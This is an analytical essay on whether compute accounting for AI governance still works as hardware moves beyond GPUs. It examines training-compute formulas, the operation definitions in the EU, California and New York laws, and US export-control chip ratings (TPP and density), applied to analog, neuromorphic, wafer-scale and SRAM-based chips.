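# Can Compute Accounting Survive a Shift Away from GPUs?

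## What compute accounting is and what it assumes about chips

Compute accounting means estimating how much computation an AI developer or data centre has used, then checking that the work its owner has declared explains nearly all of that total. "Compute" is the field's word for computing power. Training the most capable AI models takes enormous amounts of it, and governments have begun to impose duties on developers based on how much they use, for instance by requiring them to report any training run above a set number of operations.

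In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the usual case for regulating AI through computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects made by a few companies, and computing power, they wrote, "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* repeated the argument in 2025 and gave operations per second, memory, and the connections between devices as examples of what an inspector could check. Most large AI models have run on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, and the case for easy measurement relies on how those chips work.

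### Two halves, one term

In compute accounting, inspectors first measure how much computation a set of machines did, or could have done, and then match that amount against the owner's records. Suppose they estimate that a data centre performed 100 units of computation in a quarter, and its owner can show genuine records for 97. Any secret project can have used at most the remaining 3 units, so the inspectors can rule out a forbidden training run that needs 20 without searching for it.

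Early writers mostly meant only the first half. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked AI labs to try a "comprehensive" compute accounting of a single project, because labs were reporting their usage in ways that nobody could compare. They also noted that an auditor might find that an organisation had more computing power than it reported using, and so uncover activity it had not disclosed. Two years later, Krystal Jackson and colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued for standard tools that any company could use to estimate and report its compute use.

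Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Governing Through the Cloud* that they were introducing the term, and used it more narrowly, for estimating how much compute a cloud customer has consumed on a particular cluster. The estimate is useful even if the cloud company doesn't know what the customer was doing, because no single project included in the customer's total can have used more compute than that total. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, also use the term for measurement, specifically for counting the compute behind a model to see whether it crosses a legal threshold.

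The two-part definition comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, who note in a footnote that it departs from earlier usage. They aim to compare the sources of compute with its uses. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the same procedure: add up the declared and verified uses, compare the sum with what the chips could have done, and see whether enough is left over for a violation. This works only for data centres that inspectors know about, so hidden ones have to be found separately.

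Both meanings are still in use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's total compute and report it twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. This is mostly measurement, although the companies would also check the totals against the chip-hours they had billed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a form of matching. Its method records a timestamped digital fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, and the operator must later show that the declared work corresponds to that traffic.

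### How a GPU trains a model

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training adjusts the weights over many thousands of steps. In each step, the computer runs the next batch of examples through the network and scores the output against the right answers. It then works backwards through the network to find how a small change in each weight would alter the score, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that improves it.

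On most AI GPUs, the weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. The processor fetches some of the weights, does arithmetic on them and sends results back. All of this is digital. Each number is a string of bits, and a clock sets the pace for the circuits that multiply and add. On Nvidia's H100, the clock ticks somewhat under two billion times a second.

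A single GPU doesn't have enough memory to train a large model. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes before training adds any working data, and a standard H100 holds 80. Developers therefore spread the work over many identical chips, which exchange partial results over a fast network at every step. Baker and colleagues estimate that leading projects used on the order of hundreds of thousands of chips as of early 2025.

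### Operations, rates and utilisation

The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. (Floating-point numbers are the computer's version of scientific notation.) A total in FLOP measures how much work somebody has done. It is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, which measures how fast a machine can work and therefore how much it could do from now on.

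Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiply-accumulates (MACs), each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum (D = A × B + C). By convention, a MAC counts as two operations. If a layer combines 4,096 inputs with a 4,096 × 4,096 grid of weights, it needs one MAC per weight, or about 16.8 million MACs and 33.6 million operations. Anyone who knows the network's shape can calculate this count by hand.

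Peak performance is the highest rate a chip could reach, with every arithmetic circuit busy on every clock cycle. Real jobs fall short of this peak because circuits wait for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a job achieves. Multiplying the peak rate by utilisation, running time and the number of chips gives an estimate of the job's total compute.

Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. The figure looks high. Nvidia's published peak for the main server version of the H100 is about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and at that rate the same calculation gives only about 38,000 chips. Such estimates vary considerably with the peak rate used.

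Compute estimates vary even more with utilisation, which Baker and colleagues put between below 1% and around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the skill of the programmers. They conclude that there is no simple way to deduce how fast an AI chip is computing, even with instruments attached to it. This complicates the claim that compute is easy to measure, because the amount of computation a GPU could have done is much easier to determine than the amount it did.

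One problem is that "operations" has two meanings. Model operations are the distinct operations that the network's mathematics requires, whatever chip performs them. Hardware operations are all the operations the chip carries out, including repeats. Repeats are common in training because the backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and developers often save memory by discarding those results and computing them again. Scher and Thiergart describe an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The operator has not lied, but the declaration omits a third of the operations the chips performed. Engineers therefore use two measures of utilisation, MFU for model operations and HFU for hardware operations.

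The two main uses of AI chips are training and inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Inference has no backward pass, so it usually involves none of this repetition. But when a chatbot writes text one word-piece at a time, the chip has to fetch the model's weights again for each piece. An H100 can perform roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from HBM, so its arithmetic circuits mostly sit idle unless it serves many users at once. Training commonly reaches an MFU of around 50%, according to Baker and colleagues, and inference can fall far below that.

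### What makes GPUs easy to account for

Six properties of GPUs do most of the work in compute accounting, and people who write about it seldom spell them out.

GPU operations are discrete and much the same from one chip to the next. A 16-bit multiplication either happened or it did not, and it is the same on an Nvidia chip as on an AMD one, so an accountant can add the two chips' totals together. The technical appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, an essay proposing limits on AI, builds this into its definition of a "ground truth" count, which starts from the set of digital computations on which a model's output depends. Even GPU operations are not fully uniform. Brundage and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that 8-bit and 64-bit operations make very different demands on the hardware, and a plain count of FLOP treats them as equal.

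Manufacturers publish their chips' peak rates because customers want to compare products before they buy, so a regulator can read the rate off a specification sheet. If the regulator suspects that a manufacturer has understated it, Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip with known ones, or stripping it down layer by layer and scanning the circuits.

Running the same job twice on GPUs gives nearly the same answer, which makes re-execution possible: an inspector reruns part of a declared job on trusted hardware and compares the results. The small differences arise because rounding makes the answer depend on the order of operations. In common 32-bit arithmetic, starting from 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format has no room for the last digit of 100,000,001. Subtracting before adding gives 1. GPUs run faster when their parallel threads may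 add numbers in whatever order they finish, so the last digits can differ between runs. Baker and colleagues list ways to remove the differences, such as fixing the random seeds, rerunning whole batches of inputs together, and using whole-number arithmetic for inference. Hardware faults hardly matter, at roughly one to thirty memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation.

The weights are also readable, because they are digital numbers at known places in memory. Developers routinely save copies of them during training in case something crashes. An inspector can load one saved copy onto other hardware, run the next stretch of training, and check that the result matches the next saved copy. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, developers would declare weights, data, code and intermediate results for such checks, using technology that keeps the contents secret from the inspectors.

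A single chip is a sensible unit for compute accounting because factories package GPUs one by one and cloud companies rent them by the chip-hour. H100s are so alike that analysts describe whole data centres in "H100-equivalents". *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes tracking every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored building. It cites work by the research group Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them.

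Finally, big jobs are hard to hide, because they need many chips, fast networks and a lot of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find sites drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to be visible from inside the data centre as tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate and exchanging data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside world. Cloud companies often collect such data already, for billing and maintenance. Baker and colleagues chose to account for chips rather than electricity or data because high-end AI chips have few other uses and take up a lot of space, whereas electricity is used everywhere and a dataset can be stored in a small box.

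### Chips that differ from GPUs

Some of the most widely used AI chips are not GPUs. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium arrange their arithmetic circuits in large grids, where each circuit passes numbers to its neighbours, so the chips access memory less often. They still perform digital MACs on a clock, hold weights in HBM, have published peak rates and work in large networked groups, so they keep nearly all of the six properties. TPUs are more repeatable than GPUs because they can perform their additions in a fixed order. Google DeepMind relied on this when it trained the first Gemini models.

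Four other kinds of chip differ more from GPUs. Heim and colleagues define an AI accelerator broadly enough to include "novel future designs", so the rules they discuss cover these chips. The counting methods may still not apply to them.

A wafer-scale chip is one processor that occupies almost a whole silicon wafer, the disc from which a factory would normally cut dozens of large chips. This changes what a count of chips means, because one wafer-scale chip does the work of many ordinary ones, and data that would have crossed a network between them stays inside it.

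Processing-in-memory means doing arithmetic inside or directly beside the memory cells that store the data. The main processor's published peak rate does not include this arithmetic.

An analog accelerator computes with continuous physical quantities such as voltage, current or charge. This affects whether operations are discrete, how repeatable results are and, when the weights are physical states of a device, how exactly anyone can read them out.

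A neuromorphic chip is modeled on networks of neurons and usually computes only when a signal, called a spike, arrives. This changes what counts as an operation. The natural event to count is a spike crossing a connection, and the number of crossings depends on the data.

### Where the counting happens

Regulators and researchers count computation, or propose to, at four places. The first is the training run, where they count the operations used to train a particular model. The second is the chip, which export-control officials rate by its peak performance before it is used. The third is the data centre, where inspectors would compare the whole facility's total with what its owner declares. The fourth is a meter in or beside the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters that would track clock cycles or other signs of activity. *Flexible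 Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes secure processors to check how AI chips are used, suggests starting with a simple claim about how many FLOP a developer used to train a given model.

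## Counting the operations in a training run

Governments identify the most capable AI models largely by counting the operations used to train them. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, which gives regulators time to act. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, recommends using compute thresholds only to select models for closer scrutiny. It also warns that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and the wording of the laws supports this.

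### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold. Under its current text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. (A general-purpose model can do many different tasks competently, like those behind chatbots.) The developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

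The EU AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". This does not cover integer operations. It is also broader than engineers' usage because it includes assignments, which only store values. Read literally, the definition would count more operations for a chip that keeps copying weights between memories than for one that leaves them in place. The Commission's own formulas ignore assignments. Legislators left the definition unchanged when they amended the Act in 2026.

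California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". New York's RAISE Act now has the same threshold in the same words, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it imposes no duties. Neither state defines an operation. Both presumably follow the usual convention of counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations, but a developer who counted it as one would halve the total.

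According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the bill New York's legislators first passed covered models trained with more than 10^26 "computational operations" at a cost above $100 million. That phrase could have applied to almost any kind of hardware. The final version dropped the phrase to match California's law.

The phrase "integer or floating-point operations" had already appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report to the federal government when training a model used more than 10^26 such operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The forum user academia_hack quotes the passage in *What's with floating point operations and AI regulations?*

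The laws also differ on which parts of training belong in the total. The two state laws count the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The EU also counts the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, which the state laws do not mention. The same model can therefore have two different totals, regardless of which chips it ran on.

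### Two ways to estimate the total

The state laws give no method for estimating the operations in a training run, while the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models give two. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, but they steer enforcement.

The architecture method starts from the design of the network:

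C = number of passes × operations per full pass

A full pass is one forward pass and one backward pass. For large, dense language models built as transformers, the standard design, the Commission gives a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters, nearly all of them weights, and D is the number of tokens (word-pieces) that the model reads in training, counting repeats. Researchers usually write the formula as 6ND, but the Commission uses N for the number of chips. "Dense" means that the model uses every weight to process every token.

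The 6 comes from counting multiply-accumulates, each of which is two operations. For each token, the forward pass requires one multiply-accumulate per weight. The backward pass requires two, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to compute how the weight should change. The total is three multiply-accumulates, or six operations, per weight per token.

The hardware method starts from the machines:

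C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of "GPUs or other hardware units", L the time in seconds, H the peak performance of each unit in FLOP/s, and U the average utilisation. A provider may use either method, or another one, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission also expects the provider to document its assumptions.

The two methods can disagree by much more than 30%, as one of the Commission's examples suggests. "Model H" has about a billion parameters, and its developer reported 370,000 hours of training on H100s. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The architecture method would give the same answer only if the model had been trained on about 110 trillion tokens, three times the highest token count in the other examples. Either the chips ran far below 50% utilisation or the reported hours included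 other work.

### One run, worked through

Take a dense model with 4 × 10^11 parameters (400 billion) and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens (15 trillion). The architecture method gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold and about a third of the threshold in California and New York. A 30% error either way would not move it across either threshold. The error matters more for totals near a threshold. A provider could report 8 × 10^24 operations, stay within the permitted error, and have a true total of 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold.

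By the hardware method, 10,000 H100s running at 50% of their 16-bit peak would take about 84 days to do this work. If an inspector knew the number of chips and days but assumed 50% utilisation when it was actually 35%, the true total would be 2.5 × 10^25 operations, lower than the inspector's estimate.

If the developer saves memory by recomputing the whole forward pass, the chips perform two more operations per weight per token, for a total of 4.8 × 10^25. The Commission excludes recomputation, so the EU figure is still 3.6 × 10^25, and U in the hardware formula has to be MFU, not HFU. The state laws do not specify whether recomputation counts. The answer would determine whether they apply to a run of 8 × 10^25 model operations, because full recomputation would bring the chips' total to about 1.07 × 10^26.

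### The same run in other kinds of arithmetic

Suppose the developer trains the same network on the same tokens, but with different arithmetic. These are the totals if a court read each definition literally:

| Arithmetic | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Integers | Only any floating-point steps that remain | 3.6 × 10^25 |
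| Analog multiplication | Only any floating-point steps around it | Only the digital steps around it |
| Spikes on a digital chip using integers | Only any floating-point steps that remain | The additions that the spikes cause, a number that depends on the data |

FP8 is the easy case because the Commission wants all operations counted equally, "independently of floating-point precision", and the states don't distinguish between precisions either. The hardware method still requires some care, since an H100's peak rate in FP8 is about twice its 16-bit rate. A provider that measured utilisation against the FP8 peak but entered the 16-bit peak for H would report 1.8 × 10^25 operations, half the correct figure.

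The EU definition covers only operations that involve floating-point numbers, so it would miss most of the multiplications in a training run that used integers. Companies often run finished models in integer arithmetic, but training with integers is rarer. It also usually keeps some floating-point steps, such as applying the scale factors that convert integers back to ordinary values.

A court might not read the Act so literally. Article 51 refers to an amount of computation "measured in floating point operations", and a regulator could argue that this is a unit of measurement, like horsepower for engines. An integer or analog run that did the work of 3.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations would then count as 3.6 × 10^25. The architecture method supports this reading, since it uses only P and D, regardless of what happened on the chip. But the Act defines the term by reference to floating-point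 numbers, and although the guidelines treat different precisions equally, they don't extend this to different kinds of number.

California and New York could make the same argument, but their wording makes it harder. Their legislators seem to have had particular kinds of operation in mind when they wrote "integer or floating-point", and a developer using an analog chip could point out that analog operations are not listed.

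An analog chip may multiply by applying a voltage to a component of known conductance, with the resulting current representing the product. That current is neither an integer nor a floating-point number, although the converters on either side of the circuit do produce digital values. The phrase "computational operations", which New York abandoned, would have been easier to apply here.

The operation count for training a spiking network depends on the hardware. If the developer simulates the network on GPUs, the simulation's floating-point operations count as usual. On a digital neuromorphic chip, each arriving spike typically causes an integer addition, which the US laws would include and the EU definition would not. The number of spikes cannot be calculated from P and D.

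A model that falls below the EU's threshold for training operations could still face the same duties as one above it. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, and Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lets it judge the amount of training from a combination of variables such as cost, time and energy use. Benchmarks can also establish that a model has high-impact capabilities. California and New York have no equivalent, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under their laws, whatever its capabilities.

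### How well the architecture method travels

The argument for the architecture method is that the number of model operations does not depend on the chip. If the developer moved the example run from GPUs to a wafer-scale chip, or to memory that does its own arithmetic, P and D would stay the same, so the total would still be 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

The hardware method works less well, though how much less depends on the chip. It can treat a wafer-scale chip as one unit with a very high peak rate. For processing-in-memory, the published H would leave out part of the arithmetic. An analog chip has no rate in FLOP/s unless its maker declares an equivalent.

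Clusters with several types of chip cause a further problem. The Commission tells their providers to use a weighted average of the peak rates, together with one average utilisation. Suppose half the units are GPUs at 50% utilisation and the other half have ten times the peak rate but run at 10%. With a simple average of the two utilisations, the formula gives more than double the true total. To get the correct total, the provider would have to calculate each type separately and add the results.

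So the central argument is right for ordinary training, and I would expect it to hold for most digital chips.

The formula assumes that a model learns through a succession of forward and backward passes, which the Commission says is true of essentially all general-purpose models today. Even for those models, the count can vary more than the formula suggests.

Number formats can change which operations a model needs as well as the chip's workload. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a transformer without matrix multiplication that researchers had scaled to about 3 billion parameters. One way to avoid matrix multiplication is to restrict every weight to −1, 0 or 1, so that each multiplication becomes an addition, a subtraction or nothing. The forward pass and carrying the error backwards then each need one operation per weight instead of two.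 Only calculating each weight's change still needs a full multiply-accumulate, so the 6 in the formula becomes a 4 and the example run falls to 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

Sparsity has a larger effect. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. If the example model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its total would be 3.6 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU threshold. The 6PD shortcut would overstate this tenfold if P were the total number of parameters. The Commission limits the shortcut to dense models, so a provider would have to use the longer formula.

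It is less clear how to count multiplications by individual weights that happen to be zero, and the Commission's annex has no rule for them. Some chips skip these multiplications, and Nvidia advertises a doubled peak rate for the H100 when half the weights are zero in a set pattern. A count based on the full grid of weights includes the skipped operations, while a count of the operations the chip performed leaves them out.

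Long inputs add work that 6PD does not count. A transformer compares each token with the earlier ones in its input, and these comparisons use no weights. This work, as a share of the 6PD total, is roughly the input length divided by 12 times the network's width (the number of values that represent each token inside the network). With a width of 16,384, inputs of 8,192 tokens add about 4%, while inputs of 131,072 tokens add about 67%, far outside the permitted error. The Commission's footnote compares the input length with the number of parameters instead of the width, which looks like a mistake. Almost every modern language model would pass that test, however long its inputs.

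Synthetic data and reinforcement learning create a record-keeping problem. When a model generates text, it makes only forward passes, at two operations per weight per token. If the example model wrote 10^13 tokens of training data for itself, that would add 8 × 10^24 operations, nearly enough to reach the EU threshold on its own. The Commission wants discarded text included, so a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count all 100. Only the developer's logs show how much text was generated, because nobody can work out the total from the network's design or the final dataset.

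Some training methods have no agreed operation count. In equilibrium propagation, which researchers have proposed for analog hardware, the network settles into a stable state. The trainer then nudges its output towards the right answer, lets it settle again, and adjusts each weight according to the difference between the two states. An analog circuit settles continuously, but a digital simulation divides the process into however many steps the programmer chooses, so two simulations of the same training run can give very different totals. Operations are easier to count in other unusual methods. If a developer trains by testing many slightly altered copies of a model and keeping the changes that help, the work consists of forward passes, which take two operations per weight per token for each copy.

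### Who can check a reported figure

Leading developers rarely publish P and D, so outsiders usually have to guess them. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. A later clarification confirmed that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the state of the art, therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

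The European Commission has the strongest powers to check a provider's compute estimate. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. It can also demand information, which could include the training records behind the estimate.

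California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, but the report need not include a compute figure. Only the Attorney General can sue under the law, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be sued, for up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects certain employees who report violations, and their reports may be the most likely way for a false count to come out. New York's law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, with which large developers must file a statement listing their ownership and contacts. The office can require more information in that statement, so it could ask for operation counts.

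None of this is an independent measurement. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU rules, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary system, and found that all three relied on developers' own figures.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, suggests comparing the two methods' results as one way to verify a declared run. A cloud company knows how many chips its customer used and for how long, even if it knows nothing about the model, while the developer knows P and D. To hide a large run, the developer would need to keep both sets of figures consistent.

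This is where new hardware most undermines the count. The architecture formula may still work for a model trained on analog chips, but if H and U have no settled meaning for those chips, inspectors can't calculate the figure they would compare its result with. They could still confirm P by counting the weights in the finished model. D is much harder to confirm, because a finished model contains no record of how many tokens it was trained on. The architecture formula is the method least affected by a change of chip, but it also relies most on the developer's word.

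### Who can change the unit or the threshold

The Commission can change the EU threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't need a new act of Parliament, though Parliament or the member states can block it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when developments such as "increased hardware efficiency" make this necessary. Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold that covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and according to Ansari they favour raising it to 10^26.

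The unit is harder to change. The power in Article 51 does not cover the definition in Article 3, so adding integer or analog operations to it would take an amendment to the Act. It would be quicker for the Commission to add an indicator that suits other kinds of chip, or to revise its guidelines to explain how it will treat those chips. The revised guidelines would not be binding, so a provider could challenge them in court.

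California's regulators cannot change either one. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year and send recommendations to the legislature. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a new Frontier Model Division set the quantity of computing power from 2027, but the governor vetoed it.

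New York's office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act, but the Act gives it no express power to change the definition of a frontier model. The office can recommend changes in its annual reports, which begin in 2028. The revoked federal order was more flexible than either state law, because its 10^26 and 10^23 figures were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting.

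## Rating a chip for export control

Export controls apply to the chip itself, so officials don't need a developer's records. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) scores a chip on its peak performance, and the score determines whether an exporter needs a licence. The calculation is simple, but it relies on a figure from the manufacturer's datasheet that some unusual chips don't have.

The scoring rules are in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, which lists goods that may need a US export licence. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction from February of that year, contains the whole entry, which has changed since. In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed a deadline for chip designers. A much larger rule, BIS's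 *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that BIS had never enforced, and added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A law firm's client alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), includes no new chip thresholds in its list of the rule's main changes, so the February 2025 thresholds appear to be still in force.

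### Total processing performance

The score is called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

A chip's score is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so an exporter can simply multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. On most AI chips, halving the bit length doubles the rate, so the score hardly depends on the number format. If a chip's score does vary by format, the highest score counts.

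Bit length means the length of the larger input to the multiplication. Developers often store a model's weights in 4 bits to save memory but keep the numbers flowing through the network in 16. Multiplying one by the other counts as a 16-bit operation, and the length of the running sum makes no difference. (The rule is harder to apply to memory chips that multiply one bit at a time.)

BIS assumes that the peak rate equals the highest value the manufacturer claims in its literature. Utilisation does not affect the rating. If a chip has both a dense rate and a higher "sparse" rate, which it reaches by skipping zeros, exporters use the dense rate.

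### Density and die area

A limit on TPP alone would let a buyer assemble a large machine from many small chips, each just below the limit. The entry therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon, and one package may hold several. A data-centre chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table:

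| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Paragraph b covers weaker chips and applies to fewer destinations. Neither paragraph applies to chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers don't design or market them for data centres, so most gaming hardware is exempt.

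Manufacturers design chips to stay under these thresholds. Nvidia built the H20 for China after BIS introduced the density test in 2023. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368, and its density is about 2.9. Both figures are just low enough to avoid paragraph b. But the H20 reads its memory faster than an H100, which matters for running chatbots. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth. Officials imposed this bandwidth test by letter and left the control list entry unchanged.

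The applicable die area includes only "logic dies" made with non-planar transistors. In older, planar transistors, the current flows through a flat channel. Around the 16- and 14-nanometre generation, most manufacturers switched to a raised fin, which is one kind of non-planar design. BIS presumably excluded planar area to prevent manufacturers from lowering a chip's density by adding cheap old silicon to the package.

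A chip made entirely with planar transistors therefore has an applicable area of zero, so its density is undefined. The entry has no rule for this case, but the natural reading is that the density tests don't apply, which leaves only the TPP limit of 4,800. That limit is high for a chip from an old production line. Google's first TPU, a 28-nanometre digital chip, performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 736.

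The gap could matter more for analog chips. Their makers often use 28- or 40-nanometre lines, and the chips' performance depends less on transistor size. An analog chip with only planar transistors and a TPP of 4,000 would fall outside every row of the table, whereas a modern digital chip with the same TPP would fall under paragraph a or b.

Packages that mix planar and modern dies get the opposite result. Suppose a package contains a 400 mm² planar die that does the arithmetic and a 50 mm² modern logic die that controls it, with a combined TPP of 1,700. If all 450 mm² counted, the density would be 3.8 and the chip would fall under paragraph b. But only the 50 mm² logic die counts, so the density is 34 and the chip moves up to paragraph a. Memory that does its own arithmetic has the same problem if its dies don't count as logic, because its processing units add to TPP but not to the area.

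### Four ratings

The table below applies the rules to four chips, using their makers' published specifications except where noted. Nvidia's H200 is a conventional GPU with HBM. The other three keep their working data in SRAM, the fast memory built into the processor.

| Chip | Dense peak (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Density | Transistors | DRAM bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 989 at 16 bits | 15,800 | 19 | 80 billion | 4,800 GB/s |
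| Groq, first-generation chip | 750 at 8 bits | 6,000 | 8.3 | 26.8 billion | None |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | about 15,800 at 16 bits (estimate) | about 253,000 | about 5.5 | 4 trillion | None on the wafer |
| IBM NorthPole | about 210 at 8 bits | about 1,680 | 2.1 | 22 billion | None |

Nvidia's specification sheet for the H200 lists the sparse rate of 1,979 trillion operations per second. Using that figure by mistake would give a TPP of 31,700, twice the correct score.

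Groq's chip shows why the highest score counts. Its 16-bit rate is 188 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 3,008 and a density of 4.1. Those scores would place it only in paragraph b. Its 8-bit rate is four times its 16-bit rate, rather than the usual two times, which moves the chip into paragraph a.

The TPP of the WSE-3, Cerebras's wafer-scale chip, has to be estimated from its design. Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion operations per second, but this appears to assume that the chip can skip most multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. The chip has 900,000 cores, each able to perform eight 16-bit multiply-accumulates per clock cycle. At an assumed 1.1 billion cycles per second, it can perform about 15,800 trillion operations per second without skipping any, an eighth of the advertised figure. That gives a TPP of 253,000 instead of 2 million. Both are far above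 the 4,800 threshold, so the difference has no legal effect.

The WSE-3's score also depends on what counts as one chip. The wafer consists of 84 identical rectangles, which Cerebras leaves joined. If the company cut them apart, each would fall under paragraph b, with a TPP of about 3,000 and the same density of 5.5. The whole wafer gets a stricter rating, which seems right because data moves between the joined rectangles much faster than it could between separate chips.

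NorthPole falls outside 3A090. It meets the minimum TPP of 1,600, but its density is too low for the rows that start at 1,600 and its TPP is too low for the others. Yet IBM has run a language model with 3 billion parameters on a server with 16 of these chips. So TPP catches the largest SRAM-based chips but can miss a smaller one that is useful for inference.

### Licences for China

In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on licences for China. The H200 and similar chips still need a licence, although some commentary described them as freed from control. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed only how officials review applications. Officials previously refused applications by default. They now decide case by case when the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

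The H200 falls well within both limits. AMD's MI325X, BIS's other example, has a TPP of about 20,900, so the first limit seems to have been chosen to fit it. The H200 would exceed that limit if its sparse figure were used, but the rule counts only dense performance.

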